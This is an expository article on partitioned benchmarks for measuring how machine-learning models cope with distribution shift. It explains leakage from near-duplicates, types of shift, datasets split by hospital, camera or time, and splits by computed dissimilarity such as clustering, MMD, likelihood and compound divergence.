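# Benchmarking robustness to distribution shift with partitioned datasets

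## Random splits, distribution shift and partitioned benchmarks

A partitioned benchmark tests how well a machine-learning model performs on data that differ from its training data. Researchers divide one dataset into subsets that differ in some known way, such as tissue images from different hospitals or reviews of different kinds of product. They train a model on some of the subsets, test it on the rest, and then repeat the process with other subsets used for training. This modifies the usual method, which splits examples between training and testing at random.

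### Training, validation and test data

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input x, such as a photograph, with a correct label y, such as the name of the object in it. Developers usually split the examples into three parts. They fit the model on the training data. They use the validation data to compare versions of the model, choose its hyperparameters (settings that fitting does not determine, such as the size of each learning step) and decide when to stop training. They then report the model's score on the test data, which they did not use in either step.

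The third part is there because a choice among many candidates favours whichever one happened to do well on the examples used for choosing. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect in experiments on a collection of 2,047 tabular datasets. Choosing a model configuration by its test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and 92% of the datasets showed some inflation. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

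According to Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, researchers on language models for decades commonly required only that test data be separate from the training data, which a random split ensures. The justification for a random split is the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that, once the overall distribution is known, one example carries no further information about another. Identical distribution means that every example, training or test, comes from the same probability distribution over inputs and labels. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write this second condition as P_train(x, y) = P_test(x, y). Where the i.i.d. assumption holds, the average error on the test data is a fair estimate of the error on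 any further data from the same source. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), can then be expected to do well.

The result from a single random split still depends on chance, and researchers may be tempted to report only a favourable split, as Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*. The usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation. Researchers divide the data at random into k parts of about equal size, called folds; five and ten are common choices for k, according to *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026). They hold out each fold in turn, train a model on the others and measure its error on the held-out fold, then average the k errors. With five folds, each model trains on 80% of the data.

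As Pan and colleagues stress, the average describes a training procedure rather than any one finished model. It also looks more precise than it is. Any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their examples, so the errors from the different folds are not independent. Roth found that nominal 95% confidence intervals, computed in the usual way, contained the true value only 55% of the time.

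Cross-validation uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, and partitioned benchmarks borrow that idea. But random folds all resemble one another. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict the flight of small drones, describes cross-validation as an estimator for one stated way of resampling the data. Dividing the same data differently therefore estimates a different quantity.

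### Near-copies in the test set

Examples in real datasets are seldom independent. A dataset may contain five photos of the same dog, a supplier's picture and a shop's watermarked copy of it, or proteins that descend from the same ancestor. A random split spreads these related examples across the training and test sets. If 80% of examples go into training, a test example's only near-copy has an 80% chance of being in the training set. With three near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

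*E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of photographs of discarded data-centre hardware. It sorts near-identical images into groups and defines the leakage rate as the fraction of test images that have another image from their group in the training set. The leakage rate is 0.75 for a random split of the images and 0 for a split that keeps each group together.

The size of this inflation varies a good deal. It equals the share of copies in the test set times the difference between the model's accuracy on the copies and its accuracy on everything else. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, had near-duplicates in the training set, as did 10% in its sister collection, CIFAR-100. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found 8% for CIFAR-10 with a stricter criterion.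 Most models classified 99% to 100% of those images correctly, but they were so accurate on the remaining images that the copies raised their scores by only about 0.6 points.

Later audits found worse cases. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined ten collections of malicious programs converted byte by byte into images for training classifiers. In the four collections where they measured random splits, 33% to 48% of test images had an exact or near copy in the training set. When they removed duplicates from seven of the ten collections and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five and did not change significantly on the other two. Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, so they tested the effect of size separately. Enlarging a training set with more copies of its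 own images did not improve accuracy, so the drop came from removing the copies of test images.

Label quality also affects how much near-duplicates raise measured accuracy. When Lobandi and colleagues put withheld near-duplicates back into the training data, accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points against human labels but by 3.0 points against labels produced by another model. A model that has memorised a picture repeats the label of its near-duplicate group, even when that label is wrong. Machine-made labels contain the same mistakes on both sides of the split, so the repeated mistakes are scored as correct.

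Even without exact copies of test examples in its training data, a model can score well by interpolation, giving a new example roughly the same answer as its nearest neighbours in training. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) show this in *Refnd* with 11,059 short protein chains and their potency against the bacterium *E. coli*. They trained a small neural network to predict potency and scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured values. On one random split, the correlation was 0.729 for test chains at least 80% identical to some training chain and 0.498 for those at most 50% identical to any training chain. The first group had 1,494 chains and the second had 231, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on the easier chains.

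Lavertu and colleagues also compared the network with a plain linear model. Under random splits, the network scored 0.664 and the linear model 0.599. When they kept related chains on the same side of the split and matched the training set sizes, the network scored 0.505 and the linear model 0.516. A developer choosing between the two on a random split would have picked the larger model for an advantage it has only on relatives of known chains.

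A random split is a sound test of interpolation, which is often useful, and it may be the right choice if the model will only be used on relatives of known chains. But a single overall score mixes performance within familiar families with transfer to new ones, an objection *MIRAGE* (2026) raises about predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins.

### Subsets, distributions and kinds of shift

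To separate the two, a benchmark has to record where each example comes from. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring differences, write each example as a triple (x, y, d), where d is the subset, or domain, to which it belongs. Each subset has its own probability distribution P_d. The training data are then a mixture of subsets:

P_train = Σ w_d P_d

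Here w_d is the share of subset d in training, and the sum runs over all subsets. The test data are a mixture of the same kind with shares v_d.

For example, a supermarket scale might use a camera to identify the fruit placed on it. Here x is the picture, y is the kind of fruit, and d is the shop. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new examples from the same subsets as the training data, in the same proportions, so the scale would be tested on new pictures from the shops that supplied the training pictures. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses subsets absent from the training data, such as pictures from a different shop. Much of the literature, including the survey by Yu and colleagues, uses OOD more broadly, for any case in which P_train and P_test differ.

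A new shop can differ from the old ones in several ways, and they do not call for the same remedy.

In diversity shift, test inputs come from regions that the training data do not cover. For example, the new shop displays its fruit in wooden crates, and no training picture contains a crate. In correlation shift, a feature that was correlated with the label in training is no longer correlated with it, or is correlated differently. For example, the old shops sold oranges in red nets and lemons in yellow ones, and the new shop sells oranges in yellow nets and lemons in red ones. A model that relies on the nets to classify the fruit will now be wrong very often.

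Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, define both formally. They set apart the features that determine the label (the fruit's shape and skin) and consider only the others, such as crates and nets. Let p(z) be the probability of such a feature value z in training and q(z) its probability in testing. Values that occur on one side only make up the set S, and values that occur on both sides make up the set T. For features with separate values, their integrals become sums:

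Diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over all z in S

Correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over all z in T and all labels y

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. If crates appear in no training picture and in 30% of the new shop's pictures, the diversity shift is ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. If they appear in all of the new shop's pictures, it is 1, because every training picture then differs from every new one on that feature. For the nets, suppose half are red and half yellow in both places, and a red net holds oranges 90% of the time in the old shops and 10% in the new one, with these percentages reversed for yellow nets. The correlation shift is then 0.8. The square root gives little weight to features that are very rare on one side.

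Diversity shift is closely related to covariate shift, an older term for a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input the same. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the inputs for each label look the same. For example, customers may buy more clementines in December than in June, but the clementines look the same in both months. Ye and colleagues assume in their definitions that there is no label shift, and note that reweighting the examples can make a dataset fit this assumption.

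In subpopulation shift, every test subset was present in training, but the proportions change, so v_d differs from w_d. If a village shop supplied 2% of the training pictures, a model can fail on that shop's pictures and still have an excellent average score. The failure shows only when someone tests the model on that shop alone, so Koh and colleagues usually score such cases by the worst subset.

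Real differences between subsets tend to combine several of these. Each definition also requires something to stay fixed, and according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the most common mistake is to name a shift without asking whether it is believable that this part is stable. If the new shop's staff use "mandarin" for what the others call a clementine, the rule that links pictures to labels has changed as well, and robustness to crates and nets will not help with that change.

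### The partitioned benchmark in four steps

Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments on generalisation in language processing. They list "partitioned natural data" as one source of distribution shift, alongside shifts that occur naturally and shifts that researchers generate.

1. Divide. Split the dataset into subsets by a recorded attribute, such as the shop, or by a computed measure of dissimilarity.
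2. Check. Establish that the subsets really differ, in which way and by how much, and that no near-copies straddle the boundaries.
3. Rotate. Train on one subset or combination of subsets (the training condition), then on another, until each subset has had its turn.
4. Compare. For each training condition, set the ID score beside the OOD scores. The ID score minus the OOD score is the generalisation gap.

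A random split has one training condition, a sample of everything, and yields one ID score. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, show how little such a score can reveal. They divided about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in several ways and trained five models to predict where vehicles would go. Under a uniform random split, the error in the predicted end position was on average 0.6% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes. When they held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, the error was 21% higher. They also deleted the irrelevant road users from the held-out scenes, which may account for part of that increase.

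A fixed OOD split, such as training on shops A and B and testing on shop C, measures transfer, but again for only one training condition. Suppose the model scores 95% on new pictures from A and B and 70% on C. The model may rely on features peculiar to A and B, or C may have a dirty camera, so that even a model trained on C's own pictures would reach only 72% there. The single OOD score is consistent with both explanations. Rotating the subsets between training and testing distinguishes them, because it shows how models trained under several conditions score on C and how well a model trained on C scores elsewhere. Some schemes, such as Same/Other/All cross-validation, build this comparison into the design.

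### How different the test data should be

The difference between ID and OOD is one of degree, although the notation suggests two separate categories. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares the boundary to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap, and sorts test images by their degree of shift. The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* pictures the training data as an island, using fork recognition as its example. A new fork of a familiar design is near the shore. If the training forks had three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, because training data surround it but none are close on the relevant dimension. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because only its number of tines is unfamiliar. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass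 table, is far out at sea. All four tests could be labeled OOD, but a model might pass the first and fail the rest.

How much the test data should differ from the training data depends on what the model is supposed to have learned. Suppose the task is to describe what a computer program will do, given its code. If the training and test data are both Python programs, a high score shows that the model did more than memorise its sample, but not whether it learned the task or only the habits of Python programmers. Testing it on Java programs can show which. A claim that a model has a general skill therefore needs test data as unlike the training data as the task allows, and the developer decides what the task includes. If the product only has to read Python, Python programs very different from those in the training data make a better test than Java programs.

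Passing the Java test is good evidence that a model has the general skill, but failing it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because its training data may have contained nothing from which anyone could have worked out Java's rules. As Yu and colleagues observe, no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Developers who repeatedly tune a model against the Java programs are using them as a second validation set, and need to hold back another language for testing.

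## Dividing data by recorded attributes

The simplest way to make subsets is to divide the data by an attribute recorded with each example, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue sample, the year of a photograph or the style of a drawing. Researchers choose the attribute and how coarse its groups should be (single hospitals or whole countries, for instance), then assign each whole group to either training or testing.

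### Keeping related records together

Assigning whole groups keeps near-copies on the same side of the split only if related records share the attribute. Tissue patches cut from one slide always come from the same hospital, so dividing by hospital keeps them together. Dividing satellite pictures by year can separate near-copies, because the same building may appear in 2010 and again in 2016. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of datasets divided by date, includes satellite pictures whose training and test examples also come from different coordinates.

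Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with one subset for each angle. The usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a model tested at 75 degrees has already trained on the same digits at other angles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as leakage and instead divides 70,000 digits evenly among the six angles, so that each digit appears at only one.

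If the ID test patches from a training hospital come from patients who also have patches in the training data, the ID score will be too high, and the generalisation gap will look larger than it is.

### Drawing style and image source

Rotated MNIST is one of seven image collections in DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for comparing training methods.

| Collection | Subsets | Images | Classes |
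|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths and directions of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | 4 styles: photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | 4 photo datasets | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | 4 kinds of picture: art, clip art, product, real-world | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 locations of wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
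| DomainNet | 6 styles, including photos, paintings and quick doodles | 586,575 | 345 |

The subsets of the two MNIST collections are artificial, while the others come from existing differences between pictures. In Office-Home, for example, product pictures show an object without a background, and real-world pictures come from an ordinary camera (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) assembled one such collection, PACS, from four sources: Caltech256 (photos), Sketchy (photos and sketches), TU-Berlin (sketches) and Google Images (paintings, cartoons and photos). It kept only the classes that the sources had in common, which were dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Every label therefore occurs in every style, so a model tested on sketches of giraffes has seen giraffes in other styles during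 training. The standard test is leave-one-subset-out, such as training on photos, paintings and cartoons and testing on sketches.

Researchers disagree about how useful it is to hold out one style of image for testing. Li and colleagues argue that sketches and particular styles of art are scarce, so a model has to learn from more plentiful kinds of picture. They consider photos the least useful style to hold out because photos are plentiful. Koh and colleagues object that splits such as training on cartoons and testing on photos do not generally reflect the shifts that occur in practice.

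### Hospitals, cameras and other origins

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to find attributes that change in practice when a model is used in a new setting. An ecologist, for example, may train a model on pictures from existing wildlife cameras and then use it on pictures from new cameras elsewhere.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Recorded groups | Examples | Test data |
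|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species | 323 cameras | 203,029 | New cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue patch | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | New hospital |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment given to cells | 51 experimental batches | 125,510 | New batches |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Results of 128 laboratory tests on a molecule | 120,084 scaffolds | 437,929 | New scaffolds |
| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads | 47 imaging sessions | 6,515 | New countries |
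| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of 8 demographic identities | 448,000 | Same groups, scored by the worst |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite picture | 16 years, 5 regions | 523,846 | Later years, scored by the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Household wealth in an area | 23 countries, urban or rural | 19,669 | New countries |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Thousands of reviewers | 539,502 | New reviewers |
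| Py150 | Next token in Python code | 8,421 code repositories | 150,000 | New repositories |

A scaffold here is a cluster of molecules with similar structure. A separate check is needed to determine whether two scaffolds differ enough to make a hard test. CivilComments is an example of subpopulation shift because all its groups also occur in training.

Koh and colleagues put many groups into most of the training sets, including over 200 cameras and over 40,000 scaffolds. This gives a model a chance to learn which features vary between groups and are therefore unreliable.

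Koh and colleagues also kept only datasets in which the shift lowered scores substantially. They rejected, among others, driving scenes divided by location and Amazon reviews divided by product category or date. The scores on WILDS are therefore not evidence of how often a change of hospital or camera lowers scores substantially.

### Past and future

Developers train models on past data and use them on future data, so time is a natural attribute for dividing a dataset. Wild-Time contains five datasets and six tasks. In its main test, Yao and colleagues train models on data from before a cut-off date and test them on data from after it. In the Yearbook dataset, for example, a model classifies students in American high-school yearbook portraits as male or female. It trains on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and is tested on later ones. With ordinary training (ERM), accuracy was 98.0% on unseen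 portraits from the training years and 79.5% on the later ones. On satellite pictures, which cover a much shorter period, accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 54.1%.

Researchers have less freedom in choosing which time periods to hold out than in choosing which hospitals, because training on later data to predict earlier data matches no real use. Yao and colleagues instead offer a second test that moves the cut-off date forward in steps, each time training a model on the data up to that date and testing it on the next few periods.

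The records can limit how finely researchers divide data by time. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital data in Wild-Time give admission dates only within three-year ranges, so the groups are three-year blocks. Labels can also appear or disappear over the years, so for a task that sorts news headlines by topic, Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that occur in every year.

A longer gap between training and test years does not always mean a larger shift. On Yearbook, models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the later portraits were further from the training years.

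### Groups of people and institutions

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) applies the method to tables of survey answers, medical records and financial data. TableShift has 15 tasks, each a yes-or-no prediction. Several of its splits imitate gaps in data collection. For example, a model that predicts who has public health insurance trains on people without disabilities and is tested on people with disabilities, whom surveys can easily miss. Another task is to predict whether a pupil using an online tutoring system will answer the next question correctly. The model trains on data from about 700 schools and is tested on data from 10 others.

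Gardner and colleagues measured the generalisation gap with tuned models built from decision trees, using new examples from the training groups as the ID baseline. The gap ranged from 1.3 percentage points, for predicting income in a held-out region of the United States, to 34.5 points for the tutoring system. Five of the fifteen tasks have only one training subset, so methods that compare training subsets cannot be applied to them.

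Gardner and colleagues sometimes chose a split after seeing its results. For predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they first divided patients by hospital and found no gap. They then trained on the first 47 hours in intensive care, tested on longer stays, and found a gap of 6 points. For predicting which diabetic patients would soon return to hospital, they tried holding out several sources of admission before settling on the emergency room. These splits are still plausible, but a gap found by searching for one is weak evidence of the typical effect of changing hospital or admission source. To estimate that effect, a benchmark would have to fix its split before anyone saw the scores.

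### Subclasses within a hierarchy

Class labels can be used to divide a dataset that doesn't record where each example came from. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, 2021) merges classes into broader superclasses and treats the original classes as subclasses. It then randomly assigns some subclasses of each superclass to training and the rest to testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. The paper calls this subpopulation shift, although the test subclasses are absent from training.

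Santurkar and colleagues built their tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. They had to correct WordNet extensively by hand. Umbrellas and roofs are grouped together in it as coverings, although they look nothing alike. Its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats, so categories at the same depth can differ greatly in level of detail. Some entries also have more than one parent, which would make superclasses overlap. Santurkar and colleagues regrouped the classes by appearance and put categories of similar breadth at the same depth.

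They then cut the new hierarchy at different depths to make four tasks:

- Entity-13: 13 superclasses, such as mammal and appliance, with 20 subclasses each.
- Entity-30: 30 superclasses, such as fruit and carnivore, with 8 subclasses each.
- Living-17: 17 superclasses of living things, such as ape and bear, with 4 subclasses each.
- Non-Living-26: 26 superclasses of objects, such as fence and ball, with 4 subclasses each.

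Because all the pictures come from one dataset, differences in how people collected and labelled them have little effect on the results. Random assignment also makes it likely that the two sides of the split are about equally hard.

Santurkar and colleagues found in 2021 that the accuracy of standard image models fell by more than 30% in most cases when the models were tested on the unseen subclasses. To check that the task was still possible, they gave it to people. Each person saw training pictures from two unnamed superclasses and assigned pictures of new subclasses to one or the other. Their accuracy fell only slightly. The pictures therefore contain enough information for people to do the task, but people have a lifetime of experience looking at animals and objects, so the result does not show that the training pictures alone would have been enough.

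### The grain of the groups

Coarser groups usually make a harder test, because holding one out removes more from the training data. Suppose a developer has twelve datasets for training a classifier to detect harmful requests, and three of them consist of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Holding out one jailbreak dataset tests whether the classifier can handle a new collection of jailbreaks. This may be easy, since the classifier still trains on the other two. Holding out all three datasets tests whether it can detect jailbreaks without having seen any.

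VLCS and PACS differ in a similar way. Holding out one of the photo datasets in VLCS leaves three others in training. The sketches in PACS come from two collections, and holding out the sketch style removes both. Li and colleagues compared models trained within each subset with models trained on all the other subsets, and found an average drop in accuracy of 10.0% for VLCS and 20.2% for PACS. The two benchmarks also have different classes and pictures, so how coarsely they are divided is only one possible reason for the difference.

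In BREEDS, the same images can be grouped into narrower or broader superclasses. The shift is milder when each superclass contains only very similar classes, and more severe when superclasses are broad and have many subclasses.

Researchers do not have to hold out the same groups that a dataset records. GlobalWheat records each imaging session (one place, time and sensor), but Koh and colleagues hold out whole countries. If they had held out single sessions, a field in the test set could have been close to one in the training set.

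A disadvantage of coarse groups is that there are fewer of them. With five hospitals, leave-one-subset-out gives only five results, and one unusual hospital can change the average considerably. The intended use of the model should determine how coarse the groups are. For example, an ecologist should hold out cameras if the model will be used on new cameras in the same park, and continents if it will be used on another continent.

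### Interpreting a drop between recorded groups

The main advantage of dividing data by recorded attributes is that the resulting shifts occur in the real world. Koh and colleagues point out that models can be robust to artificial damage, such as added noise, and still fail when the source of the data changes.

Real shifts, however, change several things at once. Images from a new wildlife camera differ in light, colour, angle, background, vegetation and the animals they show. If a model does worse on these images, we can't tell from the score alone which differences were responsible.

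The subsets can also differ in size. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) counts 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches in PACS. Holding out the photos leaves 8,321 training pictures, while holding out the sketches leaves 6,062. In 2017, a network that Li and colleagues trained on the pooled training styles scored 87.7% on held-out photos and 54.1% on held-out sketches. By 2020, a deeper network tested by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz scored 97.8% and 79.1%. Sketches may be harder because they look less like the other styles, but the networks also had fewer pictures to learn from when sketches were held out. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they had already seen photos even when PACS held them out.

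Differences in label balance can matter even more. Across TableShift, the gap tended to be larger where the share of positive labels changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four tasks with the largest gaps also had the four largest changes in label balance. In one of them, the goal is to predict whether borrowers will fall at least 90 days behind on their payments, and the borrowers are divided by another company's estimate of their risk. This split almost certainly puts very different shares of late payers on the two sides. Researchers can reduce these problems by sampling equal numbers from each group and label, as Koh and colleagues did for the labels in Camelyon17, but this discards data and makes the test less realistic.

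Finally, the held-out subset may require knowledge that the training data do not contain, as when a model trained only on Python programs is tested on Java. In Wild-Time, one task is to predict a research paper's field from its title. Yao and colleagues observe that "neural network attack" was once a popular phrase in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. The earlier titles contain no information about this change, so a better training method might not remove the errors that a model trained only on them makes on later titles, even though those errors would matter to a user.

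## Dividing data by computed dissimilarity

Many datasets don't record each example's hospital, camera or date, and even when they do, examples from different groups can be nearly identical. Researchers can instead compute a description of each example and split the data by how much these descriptions differ. This lets them choose how different the test data are from the training data, without collecting anything new.

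### Describing examples and assigning them

Navarro and colleagues break the method into two functions. A function c turns each example into a description, which may be a single number or a long list of numbers. A function f then assigns the example to the seen part (for training and validation) or the unseen part (for testing), depending on how its description compares with the others. Researchers can change either function without changing the other. Navarro and colleagues made three splits of the same traffic scenes in this way:

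| What c computes | What f holds out | Error in end position | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of irrelevant road users | The 15% of scenes with the most | +21% | −22% |
| How much the other road users matter for the vehicle's safety | The 15% of scenes with the highest scores | +11% | +26% |
| Shape of the road network | The most distinct clusters of road maps | +13% | −5% |

The last two columns give the average change from seen to unseen scenes across five models. A predicted path counts as a collision if it comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. The safety split raised the position error least and the collision rate most, so different splits can reveal different weaknesses.

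The road-map split held out mostly long, straight roads, which need less manoeuvring than the roads in training. A very simple model that uses neither the map nor the other road users had a 5% lower position error on the held-out roads than on the seen scenes, while the errors of the other four models rose by 8% to 37%. These four models therefore probably did worse because the held-out roads were unfamiliar, not because they were harder.

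The function f can also be used to hold out a middle range of values instead of an extreme. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested models that predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to an image. They computed five properties of each image, such as contrast and hue. For each property, they held out the highest quarter of the images, the lowest quarter, or a band in the middle. The training data lie on both sides of the test data when the middle band is held out, but on only one side when an extreme is held out. In the worst case, one model kept only 20% of its ID performance when the most saturated images were held out.

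### Whole clusters

A common choice for c is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each example so that similar examples get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby embeddings, and f assigns each whole cluster to training or testing.

Most near-copies fall in the same cluster, but many clustering algorithms can separate two almost identical examples that lie on either side of a cluster boundary. *MassSpecGym* (2024), a benchmark for identifying molecules from their mass spectra, avoids this for its 29,000 molecules. It measures the distance between two molecules by the number of bonds that differ. Each molecule starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters that contain the closest pair of molecules, and stops when the closest remaining pair differs by at least 10 bonds. Every test molecule therefore differs from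 every training molecule by at least 10 bonds.

The drawback of this rule is chaining. If A is close to B, B to C and C to D, all four end up in one cluster, even if A and D have little in common. In a dense dataset, a single cluster can contain most of the examples and leave too few for a test set.

Whole clusters also seldom add up to the test size that researchers want. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026), a library of splitting algorithms, includes two that address this problem. One tries between 3 and 50 clusters and looks for a combination whose sizes add up to the target for every class. The other adds neighbouring examples to a test region one at a time, which gives the exact size but may split a cluster.

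### Splits that maximise a distance

Cluster splits keep similar examples together, but they do not try to maximise the distance between training and test data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) try to maximise the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. If each set is pictured as a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other.

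Finding the best split exactly is impractical. There are already 17 trillion ways to choose 10 test examples out of 100. Søgaard and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, because a solution to it would also solve the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit). No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of examples. They therefore use an approximation:

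1. Store the examples in a ball tree, a data structure that groups nearby points so that a program can find neighbours quickly.
2. Pick one example at random as the centre.
3. Use its k nearest neighbours as the test set and the remaining examples for training and validation.
4. Repeat with new centres and average the results of five runs.

This produces compact test sets, but they are not necessarily far from the training data. If the centre lies in a crowded part of the data, the test set has training examples close by on every side.

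The adversarial splits still affected scores in the 2020 experiments, where Søgaard and colleagues measured the share of a random guesser's errors that each model removed. A model that predicted emojis in tweets removed 12.5% of those errors on random splits but did slightly worse than guessing on the adversarial splits. The share fell only from 96.2% to 94.4% for a model that labelled words by part of speech. Søgaard and colleagues also tried a much simpler split, training on short texts and testing on the longest 10%. It was harder than a random split for some tasks but easier for emoji prediction and for sorting news headlines. Even the adversarial splits gave higher scores than newly collected text in four of seven tasks.

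Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is another distance between two sets of examples. It needs a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(train, train) + average k(test, test) − 2 × average k(train, test)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity within the training set plus the average within the test set, minus twice the average between the two sets. In a random split the three averages are about equal, so MMD² is close to 0. If they are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 respectively, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.9. Larson and Shah's library can increase MMD by swapping examples between the two sets. It can also use a form of clustering that keeps each class's share the same in both sets.

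### Rare examples as test data

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, train models on common texts and test them on rare ones. They measure rarity with GPT-2, a language model from 2019:

1. Divide the dataset at random into three folds.
2. For each fold, fine-tune GPT-2 on the other two folds and compute the log-likelihood of every text in the fold, which is the sum of the log probabilities that GPT-2 gives to its words.
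3. Put the texts with the lowest log-likelihood in the test set and the others in the training set.

The folds ensure that GPT-2 never scores text it was fine-tuned on. A variant that uses less compute skips the fine-tuning and gives GPT-2 a short prompt describing the task. When an example has two parts, such as a passage and a question about it, the score is the likelihood of the second part given the first.

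Every extra word lowers the likelihood, so long texts tend to end up in the test set. To remove this effect, Godbole and Jia group the texts by length and put the least likely share of each group in the test set. They also tried dividing the score by the number of words, but this overcorrected and filled the test set with short texts.

| Task | Model | Random split | Likelihood split | Likelihood split, length controlled |
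|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a question into a database query (Spider) | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage (BoolQ) | RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 78.9% |

The likelihood splits raised the error rates of these 2022 results by 59%, 93% and 33% in relative terms. Length explains part of the drop in performance on Spider but none of it on the other two datasets.

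Godbole and Jia also reversed the split, training on the rare texts and testing on the common ones. ELECTRA-large then scored 96.7% on SNLI and T5-base 83.9% on Spider, both better than on a random split. The low scores on the likelihood split therefore come from the rarity of the test examples, not from the difference between training and test data alone. But human accuracy on SNLI was also lower on the likelihood split (83.6%) than on the random split (88.7%), so part of the models' drop may reflect ambiguous or mislabelled examples.

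### Familiar parts in new combinations

The splits so far make the test data unlike the training data in general. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) keeps the parts of the examples alike and makes only their combinations differ. For example, if a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test can contain "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?", which combine the same parts in new ways.

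Keysers and colleagues call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. They built a dataset of 239,357 questions, CFQ, from a fixed set of rules, each paired with a query to a knowledge base. The rules are the atoms, and the ways in which a question combines several rules are its compounds. Let p be the share of an atom or compound in the training data and q its share in the test data. The two divergences are:

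Atom divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.5 q^0.5, summed over all atoms

Compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 q^0.9, summed over all compounds

Both are 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sides have nothing in common. The exponents differ because the shares of atoms should match as closely as possible, while for compounds it matters more whether they appear in training at all than how often. A compound that makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of the test data adds 0.34 to the second sum, but would add only 0.07 with the exponents used for atoms. It would add 0.50 if it made up 50% of both sides, and 0 if it were missing from training.

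Splits of maximum compound divergence (MCD) make the second divergence as large as possible while keeping the first at or below 0.02. On CFQ they differ greatly from simpler ways of testing for new combinations:

| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Query templates absent from training | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Longer queries than in training | 0.033 | 0.176 |
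| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 |

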